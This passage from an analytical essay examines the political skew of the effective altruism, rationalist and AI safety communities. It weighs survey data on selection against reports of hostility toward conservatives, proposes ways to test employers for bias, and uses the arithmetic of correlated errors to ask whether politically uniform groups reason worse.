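Deseret News (2024) reports that Americans with no religion favour Democrats over Republicans by 63% to 26%, or about 2.4 to 1. The country as a whole is split almost evenly. Since about four in five effective altruists have no religion, religion probably explains more of the community's political skew than age or education does. Its effect overlaps with that of age, though, because young Americans are less religious than older ones.

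Selection and hostility can also be hard to separate as explanations for the communities' irreligion, because the membership figures would look the same in either case. A devout person may stay away because secular ethics doesn't appeal to her, or because members treat her faith as an obvious mistake.

### Concern for strangers and the appeal of the ideas

Effective altruists tend to think that a stranger's suffering on another continent matters as much as a neighbour's, and many extend this view to animals. In the United States this outlook is more common on the left. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) ran seven studies of universalism and parochialism, terms they use neutrally. Universalism is moral regard for distant and loosely connected groups, and parochialism is regard for close and tightly connected ones.

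Their main results are correlations with conservatism, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Task | Participants | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Rate love for family, friends and all people | 3,364 | Family 0.07, friends −0.07, all people −0.20 |
| Rate values as guiding principles in life | 13,156 | National security 0.46, universalism −0.41 |
| Rate identification with country and with all humanity | 14,178 | Country 0.28, all humanity −0.34 |
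| Choose between tight and loose arrangements of moving shapes (two studies) | About 4,400 and 2,100 | Preference for tight arrangements 0.20 and 0.15 |
| Divide a fixed number of "moral units" among humans and non-humans | 131 | Share given to humans 0.32 |
| Same task with unlimited units | 263 | Share given to humans 0.14 |

The researchers used moving shapes to try to rule out that people were just repeating their party's policies, since parties have no policies on moving shapes. They acknowledge that the effects for family and friends are tiny.

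The last two studies matter most for effective altruism. Participants divided units of concern among sixteen groups, from their immediate family to all things in existence. When the number of units was fixed, giving more to strangers or animals meant giving less to those closer to them. When Waytz and colleagues removed the limit, the correlation with ideology fell by more than half, and conservatives gave as many units in total as liberals did. Conservatives therefore seem to care as much overall but give a smaller share of their concern to distant beings. Effective altruism asks people to divide limited money and time, which is much closer to the fixed-unit task.

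Concern also varies in strength. *Moral expansiveness short form* describes a scale that runs from acknowledging a being's basic moral rights to accepting obligations towards it that override everything else. A conservative could grant rights to strangers abroad without thinking she owes them a large part of her salary.

This research may not apply well to EA. Most participants were volunteers on a psychology website, and in the first study liberals outnumbered conservatives by 2,619 to 398. Waytz and colleagues found the same pattern in nationally representative American data, but they couldn't tell whether ideology shapes moral concern or the reverse. They also left out libertarians, who had scored low on universalism in earlier research. Libertarians make up about a quarter of LessWrong's respondents, so many rationalists must have joined for reasons other than concern for distant strangers.

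It's also unclear why AI safety in particular should require a wide moral circle. One effective altruist pointed out that an AI catastrophe would harm a person's family, tribe and nation as much as anyone else. Concern for foreigners isn't confined to the left, either. The Rockefeller Foundation, which has an obvious interest in the result, published a poll in which 70% of Americans supported spending 2% of the federal budget on foreign aid, about double the level before the 2025 cuts. The support crossed party lines.

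A more direct test is to describe effective altruism to people who don't know it and see who likes it. Jamie E and Moss did this with a few sentences about cost-effective charities, global poverty, factory farming and risks such as AI. Among Democrats, 67% responded positively and 4% negatively, compared with 50% and 10% among Republicans.

A survey of students at New York University went into more detail. In April 2022 researchers paid students $20 each to read a one-page introduction to effective altruism and answer questions about it, and they analysed 938 responses. Agreement with the ideas had no correlation with political orientation. The researchers also measured two traits that predict how strongly people identify with the movement:

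- Expansive altruism, a willingness to help distant others, was slightly higher among liberal students (a correlation of 0.14) and also among religious students (0.16).
- Effectiveness-focus, a preference for whatever does the most good, had no correlation with politics or religion.

The students also made three choices between policies, such as saving 1,000 lives for certain or taking a 50% chance of saving 10,000. Their willingness to choose the option with the higher expected number of lives saved didn't vary with their politics either. Utilitarian reasoning didn't differ between conservatives and liberals in this sample, though it is sometimes used to explain the shortage of conservatives.

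The researchers picked out the most enthusiastic students, the 8.8% who scored well on both traits, agreed with the introduction and wanted to learn more. These students were more liberal than the rest, with a correlation of 0.12. If students' politics follow a bell curve, a student one standard deviation to the left of average was a little over twice as likely to be in this group as a student one standard deviation to the right.

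For AI, the pattern was slightly reversed. More conservative students were a little more interested in a career reducing risks from AI (0.10), while more liberal students were more interested in reducing extreme poverty (0.13). Religious students found the argument for AI safety more plausible than others did (0.15). Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the EA Survey, found in the first wave of its national poll in 2024 that Democrats rated most causes more highly than Republicans did, but that the parties differed little on AI risk. Conservatives might therefore be more common among people who came to AI safety directly than among those who came through effective altruism, which also works on poverty and animal welfare.

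However, first impressions are a poor guide to who joins. In the NYU survey, 62.8% of students said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to effective charities, but the Centre for Effective Altruism recorded only two new newsletter subscriptions from NYU addresses over the same period. Conservatives who choose to study in Manhattan may also differ from conservatives elsewhere.

### How much the filters explain together

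One of the EA Survey's organisers compared American effective altruists with figures like these. In the 2022 survey, 77% of the Americans were left-leaning and 2.1% were right-leaning, a ratio of about 37 to 1. Age and exposure can account for part of it:

1. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 34% were liberal and 23% conservative, or about 1.5 to 1.
2. About 1.9 times as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism by the stringent standard. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 3 to 1.
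3. Dividing 37 by 3 leaves a factor of about 12.

Gallup's data and the 2022 awareness poll confirm the inputs, although the permissive standard would leave a factor of about 15. (The organiser also gave the liberal share of college graduates as 20%, which should be 30%, but the example doesn't use that number.)

Dividing further by 2.4 to account for irreligion leaves about 5, and dividing that by 2.3, the rough effect of politics on enthusiasm among the NYU students, leaves about 2. On these figures, selection could explain most of the skew.

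But multiplying the ratios is only valid if each filter works independently of the others. Young people are less religious, and graduates are both more liberal and more likely to have heard of EA, so the calculation counts some of the same people's politics twice and makes selection look stronger than it is. The true remainder after all four filters is probably between 2 and 12.

The categories don't match either, because the exposure figures compare parties while the age figures compare ideologies. Only half of Democrats called themselves liberal in 2021, so if liberals are better informed about EA than other Democrats, the exposure filter is stronger than it looks. Many of the 41% of young adults who called themselves moderate in Gallup's data would have chosen "centre left" or "centre right" in the EA Survey, but this probably matters less. Even if the moderates split two to one for the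 left, the left-to-right ratio among young adults would only rise from about 1.5 to 1.7.

The 37 to 1 ratio is uncertain because 2.1% of the American respondents can't be more than a few dozen people. If right-leaning members were half as likely as others to take the survey, the true ratio would be about 18 to 1, and the factor left after accounting for age and exposure would be 6.

A modest difference between the average liberal and the average conservative on a trait can produce a very large difference in how many of each are at the extreme. In the Waytz data, universalism correlated at −0.41 with conservatism, which implies a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between people moderately to the left and people moderately to the right. If people joined only when their universalism was at least 2.5 standard deviations above the left-leaning group's average, about 0.6% of that group would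 qualify but only 0.05% of the right-leaning group, a ratio of about 13 to 1. That would be enough to explain the factor of 12 without any mistreatment of conservatives.

The main uncertainty is whether recruitment works like this. The weak correlations among the NYU students suggest that it doesn't, at least when people first come to like the ideas. But that survey measured sympathy, and the people who reorganise their careers around EA are a much smaller and more unusual group. Nobody seems to have compared their universalism with that of conservatives who looked into the movement and decided against it.

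An unexplained remainder is therefore not evidence of hostility in itself, because it could also come from city life, word of mouth or any other unmeasured filter. A remainder of zero wouldn't rule out hostility either. Conservatives who had heard that the movement disliked them might respond coolly to a description of it, and the calculation would count their reaction as a difference in values.

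### Who disappeared between 2022 and 2024

Unlike comparisons with the general public, following the same people over time can in principle distinguish conservatives who never joined from those who joined and left. When a reader suggested that left-wing members had quit EA after its recent scandals, the survey's organisers used EA accounts and email addresses to look for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data, but couldn't find about three-quarters of them.

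| Position in 2022 | Respondents | Not traced in 2024 | Share not traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,013 | 785 | 77% |
| Centre left | 1,083 | 788 | 73% |
| Centre | 210 | 155 | 74% |
| Centre right | 61 | 52 | 85% |
| Right | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Libertarian | 152 | 109 | 72% |
| Other | 191 | 144 | 75% |
| Preferred not to answer | 197 | 165 | 84% |

The organisers saw no sign that left-leaning respondents had departed in unusual numbers, but some weak evidence that right-leaning ones had. When the groups are pooled, 67 of 79 respondents on the right (85%) were untraced, compared with 1,573 of 2,096 on the left (75%). The ten-point gap is about two standard errors, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. The organisers traced 12 right-leaning respondents, about eight fewer than they would have traced at the left's rate. The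 finding depends on that difference, and it came from a check on a different question.

Untraced respondents may still be involved in EA. They may have skipped the smaller 2024 survey, or taken it without logging in or with a different email address. In *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023), 84.1% of respondents thought they were likely to still be involved in three years. Even if all the others had left, they would account for only about a fifth of the untraced respondents.

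The organisers thought the gap might still be meaningful, because they could see few benign reasons for one political group to become less likely to take the survey or give an email address. But those on the right may be less engaged, and less engaged people are probably more likely to stop taking surveys. Right-leaning members may also be warier of attaching their names to political answers, which could be a sign of discomfort but wouldn't mean they had left the community. People who declined to state their politics in 2022 dropped out of the data at almost the same rate as the right. That fits both explanations, but it would also be expected if many of them were conservatives.

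Libertarians were the least likely of any group in the table to disappear, which is evidence against the idea that the movement drives out everyone who isn't on the left. If hostility caused the losses on the right, it was probably aimed specifically at conservatives.

If the whole gap came from people leaving, right-leaning members would have been only about 60% as likely as left-leaning members to stay for two years. Over six years, losses at that rate would more than quadruple the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning members, enough to account for much of what the filters leave unexplained. But the data are compatible with right-leaning members being anywhere from about 35% as likely to stay to equally likely.

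Many of the members whom the organisers traced had changed their political position without leaving. Of the 228 who chose "left" in 2022, 61 (27%) chose "centre left" in 2024. Of the 292 who chose "centre left" in 2022, 32 moved to the centre and only 7 to the left. Among all those who started on the left, centre left or centre, only six moved to the centre right and none to the right.

Converts from those groups therefore explain little of the small rise in the right-leaning share by 2024. Long-standing members explain little of it either, since the organisers matched at most 12 of the 80 to 100 right-leaning respondents in 2024 to people who were on the right in 2022. On the left, they matched about 470 of roughly 1,400. Right-leaning respondents in 2024 were apparently newer to the survey, or harder to trace, than left-leaning ones. Some conservatives seem to be joining, but the data can't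 show how long they stay.

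## Reports of hostility and how they could be tested

Differences in age, religion, awareness and enthusiasm explain much of the shortage of conservatives, but probably not all of it. Some effective altruists and rationalists think hostility accounts for part of the rest. Their evidence is mostly personal testimony in forum comments, often pseudonymous, and people on the left complain of hostility too. Researchers have measured political hostility in universities more carefully, and AI safety employers could adapt some of their methods.

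### Complaints from the right

After the EA Survey's organisers published the political figures for 2022, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and effective altruist who places himself on the libertarian centre-right, argued that the movement was applying a double standard. If it had so few women or so few members of a racial minority, he said, many people would take the figures as prima facie evidence of discrimination and want to fix the problem urgently. He said that effective altruists instead explain the shortage of conservatives innocently, by suggesting that liberals are more altruistic, more rational, less religious, more utilitarian or concerned about a wider circle of beings.

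Miller sees "some grains of truth" in all of these. But he can imagine a history in which socially conservative libertarians founded effective altruism because they were fed up with left-wing virtue-signalling and wasteful government programmes. The movement would then lean right, and its members would presumably have flattering explanations for the shortage of liberals.

This charge of inconsistency is hard to answer, but it is weaker as evidence of discrimination, because a skew by sex doesn't prove discrimination either. One of the survey's organisers noted that about three men have heard of effective altruism for every two women, which alone would make the movement 60% male. In 2024 it was about 69% male, so the difference in awareness explains roughly half of the surplus of men. Awareness explains a much smaller part of the political skew, so by Miller's standard the political skew should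 arouse more suspicion than the skew by sex.

Unlike a person's sex, their political views are partly views about whom to help and how, so the effective altruist community will lose some people who disagree with it, however kindly it treats them. This is a weaker defence for AI safety, which doesn't depend on a wide moral circle.

Miller inferred discrimination from the numbers, but a commenter on the EA Forum described people leaving. Responding to *Political culture at the edges of Effective Altruism*, a post about how political hostility damages the movement, the commenter said they knew several effective altruists who had moved from liberalism or libertarianism to conservatism. Some of them said so openly in EA circles, but just as many had left because they were tired of not being taken seriously. The commenter also guessed that 10–20% of the effective altruists they knew were right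 of centre, several times the share in the EA Survey. The higher figure may reflect an unusual circle of friends, a loose definition, or conservatives in the movement avoiding the survey.

The longest argument about hostility took place in November 2024, in the comments on AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment*. One commenter blamed the expectation that people use each other's preferred pronouns. Yudkowsky had said that people were welcome in the community if they would "politely accede to pronoun requests", and the commenter regarded this condition as compelled political speech. The commenter also said that members had openly described the absence of right-wingers as "keeping rat spaces clean" ("rat" is short for rationalist) and nobody had objected, but accepted that any movement centred in California would lean left anyway.

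A second commenter thought militant atheism was a more likely cause. Early LessWrong writers used religion as their main example of irrationality, and the community has never disowned this. The commenter approved of the atheism because without it newcomers would keep saying that an AI can't have a soul, but thought the community should also push back against bad ideas from the left. As a quick test, the commenter asked readers to think of three wrong and stupid things that the average Democrat believes, then imagine the reaction to posting them on LessWrong.

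Others disagreed about how unwelcoming the atheism had been. One remembered members being perfectly civil to religious people. The first commenter pointed out that Ben Shapiro and Jordan Peterson, both very popular on the right, have called the intellectual case for atheism strong. Someone replied that a conservative who admits this is not typical.

The LessWrong surveys fit the atheism explanation better than the pronoun explanation. Conservatives were about as rare among respondents in 2014 as in 2024, and pronouns were probably not much of an issue on the site in 2014. Pronoun norms might still have deterred conservatives who would otherwise have joined since then.

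### Written policies, customs and the Berkeley groups

One participant in the 2024 thread looked for an official pronoun policy at LessWrong, at the conference LessOnline and at EA Global, the main effective altruist conference series, and found none. Another replied that the EA Forum explicitly requires users to refer to people by their preferred pronouns. The EA Global code of conduct doesn't mention pronouns, but he expected organisers to treat deliberate misgendering as offensive or discriminatory behaviour. Someone else, apparently a LessWrong moderator, couldn't remember ever ruling on such a case and said they might decide it either way.

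The participant who had searched for policies thought it mattered whether this was a rule or a custom, because the two have to be changed in different ways. He also worried that conservatives who wrongly believed there was a rule would feel unwelcome needlessly. But another commenter, who spent time in several rationalist groups, expected many of them to exclude anyone who insisted on pronouns based on sex. This commenter usually said "they" for trans people and had never had trouble. The custom seems to leave room for people who disagree with progressive views of gender, as long as they avoid pronouns that others have asked them not to use.

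According to one explanation in the thread, some people on the right stay away simply because the community has many trans members. If so, a softer pronoun rule would do little to bring them in. It's also doubtful whether this should count as hostility towards conservatives, since they would stay away even if nobody treated them badly.

The commenter who had started the argument about pronouns later came to think that LessWrong tolerates dissent, but that the rationalists who meet in person in Berkeley had adopted the politics of their city. Since alignment researchers often come from those groups or mix with them, this could affect the field even if the website stayed open to everyone.

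To support this, the commenter quoted two rationalists writing in 2017. Sarah Constantin described the Berkeley community as a haven for outcasts, with "unconditional tolerance of weirdos" as its core value, and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the rationalists had taken on Berkeley and lost. But both were complaining that the community had let its intellectual standards slip and lost sight of its mission. Neither passage mentions conservatives, so they are weak evidence that the Berkeley groups drove conservatives out.

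A member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, partly agreed about the past, when the Berkeley scene had hardly any boundaries beyond who got invited to friends' parties and its one community space was open to almost anyone. Lightcone now hosts its own spaces and events, checks references, investigates suspected bad behaviour and sets standards for entry. The member thinks this has made it much easier for rationalists to keep a culture distinct from Berkeley's. That might help conservatives who found the old scene too much like the rest of the city. But references usually come from people who already belong, so the checks could also make it harder for outsiders of any kind to get in.

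### Complaints from the left and the Manifest dispute

The left's main complaint is that rationalist spaces tolerate racists. Shakeel Hashim, a former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, has said that the most dismaying part of his job was realising how much of the rationalist community was racist. The complaint reached a wide audience in June 2024 because of Manifest, a festival about prediction markets (where people bet on future events) held at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley.

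The Guardian reported that Sam Bankman-Fried had funded Lightcone and that several of the festival's guests had ties to racism or eugenics. Quillette (2024) called the report shabby journalism and described the attendees as people "simply interested in ideas". The report contained factual errors, and the Guardian corrected at least one of them. But some effective altruists complained that arguing about the errors let people avoid the main allegation.

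*My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), a pseudonymous account by someone who attended Manifest and two related events, also describes the Guardian article as flawed but agrees that the festival "platformed a lot of problematic people". By the writer's count, eight of the special guests at Manifest and LessOnline fit the label of eugenics or "human biodiversity". According to the writer, they attracted others who cared more about those topics than about forecasting, and who used euphemisms or slurs to find out whether new acquaintances shared their views. The writer still had a great time overall, found people extremely friendly and would probably go again.

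In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, Austin (2024) defended the guest list. He had personally invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, choosing notable people with something interesting to say. The most controversial was Richard Hanania, a political commentator who has acknowledged an extremist past and says he has left it behind. Austin found some of Hanania's posts distasteful but valued his public support for prediction markets. He also argued that a betting market needs people who disagree, and that many such markets attract more right-wing than left-wing users.

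A couple of months before Manifest, the organisers worried that too many provocative guests would drive reasonable people away, and Austin tried to balance them with people he considered warm and kind. When he later asked attendees whether they would recommend the festival, their average score was 9.0 out of 10, but this excludes people who stayed away because of the guest list.

The comments on Austin's post include first-hand testimony on both sides. Isa, a Black attendee, almost stayed away because of Hanania. She overheard someone ask him why Black people "perform so poorly in so many domains". Many of the provocative guests were kind to her and she felt fine afterwards, but she thought many people wouldn't have. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, said he would normally be very enthusiastic about such an event but refused to attend because of guests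 like Hanania. He later apologised to the organisers for his tone, though he still thought the invitation was a mistake.

The writer TracingWoodgrains replied that Hanania often criticises his own right-wing audience and exposes it to arguments for surrogacy, open borders and concern for animals. Commenters disagreed about whether one of Hanania's posts had insulted Black people or, as he claimed, criminals and those who make excuses for them. Jeff Kaufman suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate, since it would let Hanania push the limits of acceptable speech and claim the milder meaning when challenged.

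Part of the dispute was about which beliefs can make an event unwelcoming. One commenter argued that heated disagreement is fine, and that the problem is "exclusionary" beliefs that threaten the standing of people taking part in the discussion. Another objected that any belief will put somebody off. An opponent of nuclear power, for example, might refuse to attend a conference with a speaker who supports it. The post *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* argues that good speech can't be relied on to defeat bad speech, because some topics change who turns up.

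That argument could also apply to conservatives. If members routinely mock Christians or Republicans, people who mind will stop coming, and those who remain won't hear any objections. The two sets of complaints are compatible, because an event can welcome provocateurs who write about race and IQ and still put off a churchgoing Republican, who might dislike the provocateurs as much as Wildeford does.

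It's less clear how much Manifest can show about AI safety. Austin estimated that only 15–25% of attendees identified as effective altruists, and no EA funder sponsored the festival. But the programme included a debate on pausing AI development, several well-known AI safety researchers were guests, and Wildeford, who did not attend, works on AI policy.

### What testimony can establish

These accounts are good evidence that political hostility, or the expectation of it, has deterred some people. Wildeford stayed away and gave his reasons under his own name. The evidence that conservatives left is less direct, because it comes mostly from people describing others who left. That doesn't mean fewer conservatives were deterred, since people who expect hostility have a reason to keep quiet. The Manifest attendee used a pseudonym for the same reason, fearing that the complaint would harm future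 dealings with rationalists.

Testimony can't show how many people were deterred, because most people who lose interest in a movement never explain why on its forum, and the few who do are unlikely to be typical. People of every political view leave, so even a reliable count of conservatives who left wouldn't explain the skew without a comparison to how often others leave.

The 2020 EA Survey provides a slightly more systematic check. In it, 540 people, about a quarter of the sample, answered a question about what, if anything, they disliked about EA. They most often mentioned elitism, a lack of diversity or a lack of interest in the movement's favoured causes. The organisers put a few answers under "politics". In this group, about twice as many people called EA too woke or left-wing as called it too capitalist, but the organisers cautioned against relying on the ratio because the numbers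 were so small.

Since left-leaning members far outnumber right-leaning ones, even an equal split would have been surprising. Some of those who found EA too woke were probably centrists, libertarians or people on the left themselves. The organisers also assigned each answer to a single category, so they would have missed a complaint about politics in an answer mainly about elitism. The 2020 edition didn't ask about political views, so they couldn't check whether conservatives were less satisfied than other members.

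The people with the strongest complaints had probably left before they could answer a survey. There is weak evidence that people on the right dropped out at a higher rate between 2022 and 2024, but it doesn't show why.

### How researchers have measured hostility in universities

Universities have a similar shortage of conservatives, which has been studied for longer. Researchers have asked academics whether they would discriminate against conservatives, and have tested how academics respond to fictitious applicants.

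Inbar and Lammers (2012), in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, surveyed about 800 social and personality psychologists in two rounds. Only 6% called themselves conservative overall, though opinions on economics and foreign policy were more varied. Respondents also underestimated how many of their colleagues were conservative. In the second round, which had 292 respondents, the researchers described four decisions and asked how far a person's or a paper's conservatism would count against them, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). These are the shares who answered 4, "somewhat", or higher:

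| Decision | Share at 4 or higher |
|---|---|
| Inviting a conservative colleague to a symposium | 14.0% |
| Reviewing a paper that takes a conservative perspective | 18.6% |
| Reviewing a grant application that takes a conservative perspective | 23.8% |
| Choosing the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates | 37.5% |

Respondents who were more liberal reported more willingness to discriminate. The figures are striking because people rarely admit to discrimination in surveys. But the researchers didn't ask the same questions about liberal colleagues and papers, so the results can't separate dislike of conservatives from favouritism towards one's own side, or from a tendency to mark down any paper with an obvious political slant. The situations were also hypothetical, so nobody knows how many respondents would have acted as they predicted.

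Later surveys filled some of these gaps. For *The Liberal and Conservative Experience Across Academic Disciplines*, Honeycutt and Freberg (2017) questioned more than 600 faculty members at four California State University campuses. Liberals and conservatives were about equally willing to discriminate against each other. If that is generally true, conservatives suffer more in a left-leaning field mainly because they are outnumbered, and a right-leaning field would treat liberals just as badly.

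*Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy* (Peters et al., 2020) surveyed 794 people in philosophy from several countries. About 75% leaned left, 14% leaned right and 11% were moderates. People across the spectrum reported hostility, sometimes from their own side, but those on the right reported more of it. About half thought that ideological discrimination was never justified, while a significant minority said they were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing views. The respondents were volunteers, and philosophers who felt badly treated may have been more likely to take part. Still, effective altruism grew partly out of philosophy, and the share of right-leaning people in this sample was about three times that in the 2024 EA Survey.

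Audit studies test for bias without relying on what people say about themselves. Researchers send out applications or enquiries that are identical except for one detail, then compare the responses. For *Political Bias in the Graduate Admissions Process*, Fosse, Gross and Ma posed as prospective students and emailed the directors of graduate study at leading American departments of sociology, political science, economics, history and English. Some of the invented students mentioned working on John McCain's presidential campaign, some mentioned Barack Obama's, and others mentioned neither. The researchers found little evidence of bias when they compared how often and how quickly the directors replied, and how helpful and enthusiastic the replies were.

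This is the strongest of the university studies against the claim of discrimination, because it measured behaviour. But a polite reply takes a director almost no effort, while doctoral places are scarce. McCain was also a fairly moderate Republican, and directors who ignored his name might react differently to a student who had campaigned against abortion.

For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2015) sent 1,200 résumés to employers in a very conservative county in Texas and a very liberal one in California (Alameda County, which includes Berkeley). Applicants who signalled support for the locally unpopular party got fewer callbacks than applicants who showed no party affiliation. Supporting the locally popular party brought no significant advantage. The jobs were ordinary ones, though, and some employers may have thought it poor judgement to put party politics on a résumé.

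### Testing AI safety employers

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of EA or AI safety employers. A straightforward audit would be difficult. If 30% of neutral applicants normally get an interview, researchers would need about 290 applications in each group, or nearly 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% for conservatives. The field has few employers to send them to, and many of those hire through personal connections or set a written task early on. Staff would probably notice the fictitious applications, and reviewing them would waste small organisations' time.

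A rating experiment would be more practical. It could work as follows:

1. Independent researchers recruit about 100 people who screen applications for safety organisations, fellowships and funders, telling them only that the study is about how people judge applications.
2. Each screener rates ten realistic applications and says whether the applicant should get an interview.
3. The researchers randomly vary one line in each application. It might mention a role in a student Republican club, a student Democratic club or a debating society. A separate version could replace the Republican club with a church group, to distinguish reactions to religion from reactions to party.
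4. The researchers publish their analysis plan in advance and report the result whatever it is.

With 1,000 ratings divided among three versions, the experiment could detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The Democratic version is needed because screeners might dislike any sign of partisanship, which the communities have a norm against. The main weakness is that some screeners would guess the purpose and rate more fairly than usual. Employers who agreed to take part might also be the least prejudiced.

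Fellowship programmes could also study their real applicants. Suppose a programme with 2,000 applicants lets an outside group ask them about their politics and keeps the answers from selectors. If 100 are conservative and 20% of all applicants pass the first stage, about 20 conservatives should pass. If only 10 did, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Comparing final offers would reveal much less, because a programme that accepts 3% of applicants would be expected to admit only three conservatives. Even a clear gap at the first stage could reflect a difference in relevant experience, so the programme should also compare scores on work that assessors mark without knowing who wrote it.

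Neither test would detect conservatives who never apply because they expect to be unwelcome. One of the EA Survey's organisers has suggested an experiment that could. Researchers would show each person one of two accounts of an effective altruist conference. One account would profile only prominently liberal attendees, and the other would profile a mixture that includes conservatives. If conservatives who read the mixed version were much more interested in joining, the movement's image would be part of the problem. For AI safety, the experiment could describe a research fellowship instead and use conservative computer-science students as participants, since they are much closer to the field's potential hires than the general public is.

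## What theory and experiments in other fields say about politically uniform groups

Conservatives are scarce in the communities around AI safety, whether because of selection, hostility or both. Their scarcity damages research only if people with similar politics tend to make the same mistakes, or fail to catch each other's. Researchers have looked for this kind of damage in psychology, in immigration research and on Wikipedia. Scholars have also long debated, partly using mathematics, when a varied group should do better than a uniform one.

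### How sameness could damage research

The best-known argument that political uniformity harms a field is *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, 2015). The paper says that academic psychology lost nearly all of its once considerable political diversity in fifty years, and that this can undermine the validity of research in social psychology.

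Politically uniform groups risk sharing blind spots. Duarte and colleagues discuss a study of "denial of environmental realities" in which one sign of denial was agreeing that the earth has plenty of natural resources as long as we learn how to develop them. That is an opinion about technology and economics, but the researchers seem to have treated the opposite opinion as fact. A conservative colleague would probably have objected before the study was published.

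People also check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe a classic experiment in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Each reviewer saw one of two versions, which differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly better when the activists had higher well-being. In a later experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left. Reviewers in a politically mixed field may be just as biased, but they lean in different directions, so a weak paper is more likely to reach a reviewer who wants to find its mistakes.

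Politically uniform groups can leave some questions unasked. Psychologists had long reported that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals, but they had mostly asked about groups that conservatives tend to dislike. When later researchers added groups such as businesspeople and conservative Christians, they found that liberals were prejudiced too. Even if each earlier study had been competent, the literature as a whole would still have been misleading.

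People who disagree with a large majority often keep quiet, so the majority doesn't hear their objections and overestimates how much everyone agrees. Croatian Wikipedia is an extreme, right-wing example. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the site for years, gave its articles a far-right slant and blocked editors who objected. Serbian Wikipedia was similar in size and faced similar threats but largely avoided such a takeover, and the study describes the political divisions among its editors as a strength.

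Nobody knows how lopsided a field must be before these problems become serious. Scientists are supposed to test each other's claims before accepting them, a norm the sociologist Robert Merton called organised scepticism. Jussim (2023) guesses that this norm starts to fail on politicised topics when one side outnumbers the other by about three to one, though he admits that there is no empirical answer. In the 2024 EA Survey, the left outnumbered the right by about sixteen to one. But it isn't obvious how much of AI safety is politicised, and his guess applies only to topics that are.

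### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose that N people estimate the same quantity and somebody averages their answers. If their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel, and the variance of the average is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one person's error. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance is larger:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Setting this equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that the group is really worth:

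n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.2, the average of a hundred judges is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones, and adding another nine hundred barely improves it. Averaging doesn't remove the error that all the judges share, so at a correlation of r, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges.

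Political sameness matters here only if it correlates people's errors on the question at hand. Errors can also be correlated because people took the same courses, read the same papers or trust the same forecasting model. If half of the hundred judges at r = 0.2 were replaced with people from the other political camp, the benefit would depend on how much of the correlation came from politics. If politics accounted for all of it, so that errors in one camp were uncorrelated with errors in the other, the mixed group would be equivalent to about 9.3 independent judges, nearly double the original 4.8. If politics accounted for only a tenth of the correlation (0.02 out of 0.2), the mixed group would be equivalent to about 5.05 independent judges, only slightly more than the original group.

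Adding a few dissenters also helps much less than balancing the group. If 95 judges come from one camp and five from the other, and politics is again the only source of correlation, a simple average is as accurate as that of 5.3 independent judges. Reaching 7.6 would require giving the five dissenters more than a third of the total weight. Few groups would do that for 5% of their members, and dissenters who keep quiet get no weight.

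The formula favours the mixed group by assuming that everyone is equally accurate. But even if the fifty newcomers each had twice the error variance of the people they replaced, and politics accounted for the whole correlation, the mixed group would still be worth about 6.2 judges, more than the uniform group. So variety can sometimes make up for lower individual accuracy, at least when people average their guesses.

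### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a similar claim about groups that search for a good answer instead of averaging guesses. They present a computer simulation, then a theorem to explain the results.

In the simulation, 2,000 possible answers lie on a circle, and each has a random value up to 100. A problem solver is one of 1,320 possible lists of three step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps improves the value. In a group, each member starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends when nobody can improve on the answer.

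In Hong and Page's simulation, groups of ten problem solvers drawn at random averaged 94.5, while a group of the ten best individuals averaged 92.6. With groups of twenty, the gap shrank to about one point. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, which created 6,840 possible problem solvers, the random groups of ten scored about two and a half points higher than the best individuals. The best individuals tend to use similar steps, so they get stuck in the same places.

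The theorem rests on these main assumptions:

1. Every problem solver returns an answer at least as good as its starting point.
2. No problem solver always finds the best answer.
3. Whenever an answer isn't the best one, at least one problem solver in the pool can improve on it.
4. One problem solver is better than all the others.

Hong and Page conclude that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger draw. For every answer short of the best, a large enough random group contains someone who can improve on it, so the group always reaches the best answer. If the larger draw is big enough, the group of top performers consists of copies of the single best problem solver, who sometimes stops at a worse answer.

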